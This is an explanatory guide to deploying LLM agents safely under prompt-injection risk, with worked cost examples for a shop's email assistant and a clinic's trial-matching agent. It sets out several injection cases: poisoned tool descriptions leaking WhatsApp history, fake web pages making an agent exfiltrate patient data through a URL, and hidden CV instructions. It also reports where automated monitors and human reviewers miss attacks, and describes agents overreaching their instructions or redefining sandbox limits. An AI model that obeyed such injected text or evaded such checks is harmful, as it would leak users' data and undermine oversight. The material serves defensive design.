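The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, recommends that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies suggest ranking actions by likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse them. Their examples of actions that need approval include deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.

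The shop should require staff approval for large refunds but not for small ones. A review that takes a minute costs 33 cents at $20 an hour. If the reviewer catches half of the bad refunds, review saves an average of $250 on each $500 refund that an attacker caused, so it is worthwhile if attackers cause more than one in 750 refunds of that size. For $20 refunds, the threshold is one in 30. The shop should also require approval for any message that would send customer records to an unfamiliar address.

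### What the reviewer needs to see

An action can look harmless to someone who does not see the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the request does not show what the report contains.

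The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's limits. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
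| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the summary sentence is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The shop's staff might do worse, since they would see far fewer unsafe requests and have less reason to expect them.

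For a refund, the screen should show who bought the item, who sent the email, what the buyer paid and what the policy allows. Ordinary software should fill in these details from the shop's records, because an injection could have changed the assistant's account of the case. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice when an agent misleads them, by giving 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents. In one task, people chose a job candidate after a hidden note in a CV had biased the agent's advice. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed the attack. The researchers concluded that a good warning interrupts the person's work and takes little effort to verify.

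### How often people approve without looking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they read plans more critically than individual requests.

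Better evidence comes from Anthropic's test described earlier, in which only 13.6% of paid testers refused a dangerous command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

Many people avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

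*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. Software therefore shouldn't stop asking for approval just because a user has approved many actions in a row. The study suggests showing users whether an action can be undone, with a stronger warning if it can't.

Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Others first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 40% fewer approval requests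 but let through 60% of the overreaching actions, mostly because their rules told the agent to ask first and they then approved the request. The experiment involved no attacker, but an injection could lead to the same kind of request.

The shop can measure how carefully its staff review refunds by occasionally planting a bad one in the approval queue. If staff catch only 5% of the planted refunds, reviewing $500 refunds saves more than it costs only when attackers cause more than one in 75 of them.

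### An approved tool that changed

Approval can also go out of date. Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with an agent that could read and send WhatsApp messages. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the researchers connected the agent to a second service, which they controlled. The service offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it.

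The service later changed the description of its fact-of-the-day tool, the text a model uses to determine what a tool does and when to use it. The new description contained injected instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. The user's software didn't notify them of the change or ask for approval again. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, it sent their chat history to the researchers' number. The agent never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool, because the description was already in its context.

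The user still had to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and didn't display the whole message at once. The researchers also got an agent to leak a user's contacts by sending the user a WhatsApp message, without any malicious tool.

This was a demonstration, and the company sells security software for agents. But it shows that approval should apply to one version of a tool and lapse when the tool changes. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends restricting agents to a list of approved tools and versions, and checking them regularly. The confirmation box should also show the recipient's name, if known, and the message's full contents.

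### Automatic checks instead of constant requests

An agent can ask for approval less often if it runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and asks only when it needs to go outside those limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%, but adds that the method works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

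Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the remaining requests with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. A probe scans what tools return and adds a warning to the agent's context if the text looks like an injection.
2. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files.
3. A language model makes a quick decision about every other action, and is instructed to block when in doubt.
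4. If it would block the action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

In a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the test data most similar to an outside attack. The quick decision alone missed 1.8% of these attempts but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The full classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

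Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack the classifier and used the results to improve it. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Only about 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so there were few successful attacks for it to prevent.

An independent test found much higher error rates when users' requests were vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code and two other coding agents. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and blocked 19 of 52 actions that stayed within it. The other two checkers approved 80% and 93% of out-of-scope actions.

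In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read stated the limit that the action broke. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. When the researchers added the missing limits and submitted the same actions again, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% and blocked fewer legitimate actions. The test didn't include attackers who adapt to the checker, so checkers may miss deliberate attacks more often.

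A checker for the shop's refunds would likewise need more information than a request to clear the inbox. The shop should write down who can get a refund, for how long and up to what amount. Ordinary software can enforce most of these limits, leaving the checker to decide questions such as whether a complaint deserves a goodwill payment.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with this feature than with manual approval. The automated reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2% when they included deletion and tampering, though they thought many of the missed cases weren't serious. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and OpenAI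 says not to treat it as a guarantee of security.

### Showing what a link would send

An agent can leak private information just by opening a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check for this. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations builds an index of public web addresses. If the exact address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

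OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites, but some of them redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also cause so many false alarms that people might learn to click through them. OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that when its software detects that information from a conversation would go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks them to confirm.

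An approval request that shows users what data they would lose is easier to judge than one that asks them to open a long web address. This check covers only data leaving through the address, so a page that passes can still contain an injection.

### Two checks can fail together

If a detector misses 5% of attacks and a reviewer misses 20%, 1% get past both, provided the reviewer is as good at catching the attacks the detector missed as at catching the rest. If every attack that fools the detector also fools the reviewer, 5% get through, the same share as with no reviewer.

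Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers shows how this can happen. Auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16, but they caught only six. Some dangerous commands probably resembled harmless ones, so both missed them. Adding human review to the classifier would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

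Checks are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different information. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content its tools return. An injection on a web page can mislead the agent, but its text doesn't reach the classifier directly. A sentence that misleads the shop's assistant could also mislead a second copy that read the same email, or an employee who relied on the assistant's summary.

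Withholding information can also make checkers miss more, however. Once Yang and colleagues had stated the limits, letting the checking models read what the agent's tools had returned reduced their miss rate from 9% to 2%. The researchers did not test whether an injection in that text could mislead the checkers. The shop can avoid much of this trade-off by giving its checker the order record instead of the customer's email, because the record contains most of the facts the checker needs and little that a customer can write.

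### Logs and early warnings

Some attacks will get past every check, so the shop also needs to notice them. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can be an early warning.

For example, the shop could monitor the refund requests its software rejects for exceeding what the buyer paid. An honest customer might occasionally trigger a rejection, but five in an afternoon would be a good reason to stop automatic refunds and read the emails. However, an attacker who has practised on a copy of the assistant may succeed on the first try, so a log without rejections doesn't prove that the shop is safe. Staff should also compare the refunds paid with the items customers returned.

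The assistant shouldn't be able to change the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to them and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. It also warns that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs can look legitimate, which delays detection. The shop should therefore record which email came before each refund, as well as the assistant's request.

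### What a daily cap does

The last section's $500 daily cap on refunds limits the loss whatever the attack success rate. The table shows the shop's expected monthly loss from 1,000 malicious emails, with and without the cap. We assume that the emails arrive evenly over 30 days, each is a request for $500, and no genuine refunds use up the cap.

| Attack success rate | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $500 daily cap |
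|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1,000 | $970 |
| 12.8% | $64,000 | $14,800 |
| 56.87% | $284,000 | $15,000 |
| 100% | $500,000 | $15,000 |

If the shop's original estimate of 0.2% is right, the cap saves almost nothing. But even if the shop is badly wrong about the success rate or the number of attackers, the cap limits its losses to $15,000 a month. Staff can reduce the maximum loss by checking the accounts more often. If they stop the attack after a week, the shop loses at most $3,500, and if they stop it on the first day, it loses at most $500.

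OpenAI notes that companies with human customer-service staff already use ordinary software to limit the refunds each customer can receive. The shop could add a per-customer limit alongside its daily cap, making it harder for one person to use up the whole $500.

### Delays, backups and revoked credentials

The shop can also hold refunds overnight so that staff can check the day's list and cancel suspicious ones before any money leaves. Several refunds that follow nearly identical emails are easier to spot in a list than one at a time. Customers would wait an extra day, and the delay would help only if someone read the list.

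If an injection makes the assistant delete or alter order records, the shop can restore them from a backup, as long as the assistant can't change the backup. With nightly backups, the shop could lose up to a day's changes. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends keeping earlier versions of the agent, so that operators can return to one that worked. The shop's saved versions should include any notes the assistant keeps between sessions, because an injection stored in those notes could survive a restart.

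The assistant's credentials, the digital keys it uses to reach other systems, should expire when a job is finished, and staff need a quick way to revoke them sooner. An attacker can use a stolen permanent key until somebody discovers the theft, but a key that lasts an hour can be used for an hour at most. The agencies advise organisations to rehearse their response to a compromised agent. At the shop, someone should learn in advance how to stop refunds and revoke the keys.

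### Why a leak can't be undone

None of these measures can recover leaked data. A backup doesn't help when a thief copies the shop's customer database, because the original is still there. The shop can't delete the thief's copy or find out how many other people have it. When an agent leaks data through a web address, the data may be in the attacker's server logs before anyone notices. Changing a leaked password makes it useless, but the shop can't change its customers' names and home addresses.

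Noticing a leak therefore helps protect only the data that hasn't left yet. Suppose the shop has 20,000 customers, so the $2 million loss from a full leak works out at $100 per customer. If nothing limits how many records the assistant can read, the whole database could leak within minutes. If the lookup tool stops after 400 records a day, a leak that staff end on the first day would cost at most $40,000. That is about two months' gain from the assistant, but it probably wouldn't bankrupt the shop.

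## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or do without a language model

The shop would probably survive a $40,000 leak, but it shouldn't accept that risk if the assistant can do most of its work without reading 400 customers' records a day. The shop still has to decide whether to deploy the assistant as planned, deploy it with less access, keep a person in charge of each action, or use other software.

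### The questions to ask, in order

1. Does the job need a language model? The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests looking at other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value, as ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports. A web form that asks for an order number and a reason can start a return without any model.
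2. Would the system be worth having if nobody attacked it? The expected-cost test answers this, using an error rate measured on real work.
3. What could an attacker do if they controlled everything the model wrote? The developer lists what the system can read and do, and estimates the worst loss, including losses to other people. If everyone affected could bear that loss, and the benefit exceeds the expected loss at a pessimistic attack success rate, the organisation can deploy the system.
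4. If not, can ordinary software remove or cap the dangerous access? If the reduced system passes the same test and is still useful, the organisation can deploy it with less access.
5. If the job needs the dangerous access, can a person make each dangerous decision? That person needs enough time, and facts that the attacker can't alter.

If the answer to the last question is also no, the organisation should use other software or leave the work to its staff.

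Developers have reason to plan for an attacker in full control, even though the best models resist nearly every recorded attack. Measured success rates for a single model have ranged from under 0.1% to more than 50%, depending on the test, whereas a developer can find out exactly which tools a system has. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the NCSC took a similar view in interim guidance in August 2026, which advises organisations not to rely on a model's built-in safety features.

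The NCSC instead asks first how much autonomy an agent needs, whether it should only make suggestions, act with a person's approval, or act alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger its controls have to be. A small shop will probably find it easier to start with what the assistant can access, because an assistant that can do little harm needs little supervision.

Each outcome needs its own evidence, and each can stop being the right one.

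| Outcome | Evidence needed | Signs that call for a fresh decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | A measured error rate, and a complete list of tools and data showing that an attacker could do little harm | Someone connects a new tool or private data, or people start using the output for bigger decisions |
| Deploy with less access | Tests showing that the limits hold whatever the model writes, and an estimate of the usefulness that remains | Someone raises a limit or changes the software that enforces it, or losses approach the cap |
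| Keep a person in charge of each action | The share of planted bad requests that reviewers catch, and the time they need | Reviewers approve almost everything, or requests arrive faster than they can read them |
| Use other software | A comparison of costs and errors with the language model | A new design does the job without the dangerous access |

The last row deliberately omits a better benchmark score because, if one successful attack would be ruinous, lowering the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1% helps but doesn't change the decision.

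### A summariser that can only write summaries

Suppose the shop's staff use a model to summarise public web pages, such as product reviews and manufacturers' announcements. An employee supplies an address, ordinary software fetches the page, and the model writes a summary. The model has no tools and no private data, and it starts afresh with each page. The software displays the summary as plain text, without links or images, so opening it can't send data out.

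An attacker who controlled the model completely could make it write a false summary. For example, a manufacturer might hide an instruction on its web page for the model to praise its kettle, and an employee might believe the summary for a while.

In an invented example, staff use a language model to summarise 1,000 web pages a month, and each summary saves $1 of their time. If 2% of the summaries are wrong and each mistake costs $5, ordinary errors cost $100 a month, which leaves a gain of $900. Attackers would have to spoil another 180 summaries a month to wipe out that gain. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, the staff would come across an injection about once every ten years. Even if injections were 1,000 times as common and every one worked, they would spoil about eight summaries a month and cost about $40.

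The shop can therefore use the summariser as it is and tolerate its failures. The shop needs a rough error rate, but it doesn't need to commission an attack test or buy a detector.

This depends on what people do with the summaries. If an employee ordered $20,000 of heaters because a summary left out a recall, the estimate of $5 per mistake would be far too low, so anyone placing a large order should read the original page. The answer would also change if the shop passed the summaries to an agent that could act on them. An injection could make the summariser include an instruction in its summary, and the agent might follow it.

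### The email assistant with less access

The shop's original email assistant fails the test because an attacker who controlled it could take the customer database. The shop can remove that access. In the revised design, a customer logs in before writing, ordinary software gives the assistant only that customer's orders, and replies go only to that customer. The refund software pays only to the original card and pays out no more than $500 a day.

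Suppose staff now answer the one email in ten that concerns a recalled product, a large refund or a customer who can't log in. The assistant then answers the other 9,000 emails a month, which saves $18,000, and makes ordinary errors that cost $900.

| | Original plan | With less access |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain before attacks | $19,000 | $17,100 |
| The most attackers could cost the shop in a month | More than $2 million | $15,000 in refunds |
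| Gain in the worst month | Bankruptcy | $2,100 |

The restrictions cost the shop $1,900 a month, but it no longer needs to know how many attackers will write or how often they will succeed, because it would still make a small gain if they took the whole refund allowance every day. If ten malicious emails a month each asked for $500 and 12.8% of them worked, the gain would be $16,460.

The assistant is no better at resisting injection than before, but it can tolerate failures because the surrounding software limits the damage from each one and the total damage. OpenAI similarly recommends choosing limits by asking what controls a human employee in the same job should have.

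The evidence for this design comes mainly from testing the limits. Testers can leave the model out and write tool calls that request a $5,000 refund, a refund on a stranger's order, and two simultaneous refunds that together exceed the cap. If the software refuses all of these, an injection that produces the same calls will fail too. This result stays valid when the shop changes its model, unlike a measured attack success rate.

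The testers should also try to make the assistant change its own limits. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports two kinds of attack described by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP. In one, an agent's output redefined the boundaries of its sandbox. In the other, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the ones the attack needed. The shop should therefore keep the $500 figure somewhere the assistant can't edit.

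### Confidential records and the open web

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to match patients with clinical trials. For each patient, the agent reads the medical record, searches the open web and opens the most promising pages. This combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta. An attacker could publish a page about a fake trial, with instructions to check eligibility by opening a web address that ends with the patient's name and diagnosis. The instructions look like part of the job, and the attacker has the information as soon as the agent opens the address.

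An agent built into a browser may be able to expose records without a tool for reading them. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four, an injection on one page could use the agent to read data from other sites, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). If a nurse had the records system open in such a browser, a malicious page on another site might be able to reach the records.

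The clinic would benefit from the agent if nobody attacked the system, but an attack could at worst expose every record the agent can open, and patients would bear most of the harm. Giving the agent access to one record at a time would limit each leak to one patient. But a page that attracted the agent while it was working on one patient's record could attract it again when it worked on the next.

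Having a person approve each web address wouldn't solve the problem either. With 500 patients a month and 20 pages for each, someone would have to judge 10,000 addresses a month. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the most helpful screen still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests.

No test the clinic could afford would show that the agent's attack success rate is low enough to justify using it in this form. Suppose the agent opens the fake trial's page for 50 patients a month, or 3,000 times in five years, and the clinic would accept a 1% chance of any leak in that time. If the visits were independent, the attack would have to succeed less than once in 300,000 visits. By the rule of thumb from earlier, the clinic would need to see about 900,000 attacks in a row fail to be confident of that. The attacker could also rewrite the page at any time, so the test results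 might no longer apply.

The clinic can still get most of the benefit by splitting the job. One agent searches the web for trials and has no access to records. Ordinary software reduces each listing to fixed fields, such as the condition, the age range and the location. A separate program compares these fields with the patients' records and has no outside connection. It may not need a language model, since a database can match ages and diagnoses. A doctor then checks each match before anyone contacts a patient.

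This design prevents the leak, but a fake trial could still reach the doctor's list. Fogel says attacks can work even when an agent has only two of the three properties in the trifecta, and he calls such access rules "helpful heuristics" rather than complete defences. The clinic also can no longer use the agent to search for answers to a question about a particular patient.

A company that uses ChatGPT can buy a ready-made version of the same restriction. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off other features, including agent mode. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

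Limits enforced by software can also have faults. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that in November 2026 researchers bypassed Lockdown Mode and OpenAI had to repair it. A clinic that relied on the setting should have treated this news as a reason to review that decision, even after the repair.

### What the NCSC, OpenAI and Anthropic accept

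In NCSC advice from December 2025, David C wrote that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He also advised buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their products reduce it. The advice gives no maximum failure rate, so each organisation has to decide what it can tolerate.

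The NCSC's later publications are consistent with this. In August 2026 it called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). Joint guidance it helped write advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, TechInformed reports. Neither document bans agents. The shop's restricted assistant follows this advice, unlike the clinic's original agent.

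In December 2025, OpenAI was more willing than the NCSC to accept the risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Atlas is a browser whose agent can click and type as the user would. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack this agent, and one attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then released a version of the agent trained to resist the new attacks and kept the product available.

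In March 2026, OpenAI still compared prompt injection to social engineering, meaning attacks that work by deceiving people. It described a malicious email that posed as a routine message about staff changes and said the assistant had full authorisation to process employees' details. In testing, this attack on ChatGPT had worked half the time. OpenAI argued that spotting such a message is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, so designers should limit what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI's undated page *Understanding prompt injections* also calls prompt injection a type of social engineering.

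The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses, and people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. The article argues that the comparison shifts responsibility to users or suggests that agents falling for scams is acceptable because people do too.

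The objection is partly right. A user can't retrain the model, yet OpenAI advised users in December to limit the accounts an agent could access, check its confirmation requests and avoid broad instructions. But the comparison doesn't have to excuse the developer, who has more reason to limit the damage if nobody can stop every deception. OpenAI drew that conclusion in March, and Lockdown Mode puts it into practice, though OpenAI says most users don't need it.

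The Decoder also concludes that agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents, partly because targeted attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 more than 30% of the time. That figure appears to be Gray Swan's result for ten attempts, and newer models do much better. The conclusion about confidential documents still holds for an agent that also browses the open web, because it doesn't depend on the exact rate.

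Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* calls a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" and says that no browser agent is immune. It also announces that the company's browser extension is moving from a research preview to a beta version for everyone on its Max plan. A meaningful risk can still be worth taking, depending on the user. At the same 1% rate, someone who uses the extension to compare train times risks much less than someone who is logged in to a bank.

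Anthropic's browser test results have improved since that announcement in November 2025, but they don't show whether the company would still call a 1% rate meaningful.

### Who bears the loss

A vendor that releases an agent accepts a risk partly on its users' behalf. Suppose a browser agent saves each of a million users $100 worth of time a year, and prompt injections cost ten of them $10,000 each. The total yearly benefit is $100 million and the total loss is $100,000, or ten cents a user, so the vendor has a good case for releasing the agent. But the ten victims may have no share in the vendor's revenue and no way to recover their money.

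The comparison with card fraud is imperfect because card companies write off some of the losses themselves. A vendor could do the same by promising to compensate victims. If its estimate of the risk were correct, the promise would add ten cents a year to the cost of each account. In practice it would cost more, because some people would make false claims and a leaked medical record is hard to put a price on. A promise limited to stolen money would still give the vendor a reason to estimate the risk honestly.

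OpenAI leaves part of the decision to users. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on features with risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and says that some users may be comfortable with those risks. The label helps users who are risking their own data, but not the clinic's patients or the shop's customers, who never see the settings page. So the shop should count its customers' losses as its own when it decides, whether or not a court would make it pay.

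### Normalization of deviance

A decision that was right at first can go wrong gradually. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organisation gets used to breaking its own safety rules. Engineers had seen damage to rubber seals in the boosters on space shuttle flights before Challenger was lost in 1986. Those shuttles had returned safely, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable.

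Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) recommends in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He warns that when companies let a model's output trigger important actions and nothing usually goes wrong, they lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In *Secure By Design roundup*, Adam Shostack (2026) endorses the warning and says people are coming to accept defences in AI systems that would be shocking anywhere else.

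If the shop's assistant still had access to the database and received ten malicious emails a month, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the shop would have a 79% chance of going a year without a leak. After such a year, the owner might feel safe enough to give the assistant more access. But 120 failed attacks would show only that the success rate is probably below 2.5%. At 2.5%, the chance of a leak in the following year would be about 95%.

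David C fears that the industry could face a wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection. He compares this to SQL injection attacks, which he says peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites but before most of those sites had protected themselves.

Refusing useful tools also has drawbacks. The shop would give up $17,100 a month if it rejected its restricted assistant, and the clinic's patients might miss a trial that could help them. An organisation that waits for a complete fix may wait forever. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC says agents are likely to bring significant benefits where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low risk.

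Relaxing a rule isn't always normalization, either. Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code's users to approve most actions, but it first measured how many dangerous commands users and its classifier each caught. Those measurements are open to question, but they are a better reason for a change than a year without incidents.

The reply is convincing for the shop's restricted assistant, because the shop can afford its worst month, but much less so for the clinic's original agent, because splitting the job keeps most of the benefit. Both organisations can guard against Rehberger's problem by writing down, before they deploy, why each limit exists and what evidence would justify loosening it. Before raising its refund cap to $1,000 a day, for example, the shop would need good evidence about attack rates, because attackers could then take up to $30,000 a month, which is more than the assistant earns.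 The original cap made that evidence unnecessary.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The law leaves much of this judgement to the organisation. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. That probably includes software that scores job applicants' CVs, since the Act lists employment as a high-risk field, but probably not an assistant that answers a shop's email.

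*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. The article has separate requirements for errors and attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through backups. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

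The article doesn't name prompt injection, but its list of attacks that developers should address where appropriate includes inputs designed to make a model err. A CV with a hidden instruction seems to fit that description. The article sets no maximum error rate or attack success rate, and it leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

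Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include employment, education and access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

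A system put on the market before the rules start to apply to it generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

### ETSI's security standard

ETSI, a European standards organisation, covers a wider range of systems. It published TS 104 223 in April 2025 and replaced it that December with a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The deadline for national standards bodies to adopt the new standard and withdraw any that conflict with it is 30 September 2026. Companies have to follow the standard only if a contract or another rule requires it.

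The standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software. An organisation must document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plans for reducing them before deciding to create a system. It must design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and give it only the permissions it needs on other systems. No one can promise that a language model will withstand every injection, but the requirement applies to the whole system, so the shop can meet it more convincingly with a refund cap than with a better model.

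ETSI also accepts that some risk will remain. Organisations choose their controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the system's operator, which must then tell the users. A vendor's warning label may help meet this duty, but the standard doesn't cover who should pay if the harm it warns about occurs.

The operator must test the system before deploying it. An employer that bought CV-scoring software, for example, would have to test it with hidden instructions of its own. Developers should treat a major update or change of model as a new version that needs new security tests.
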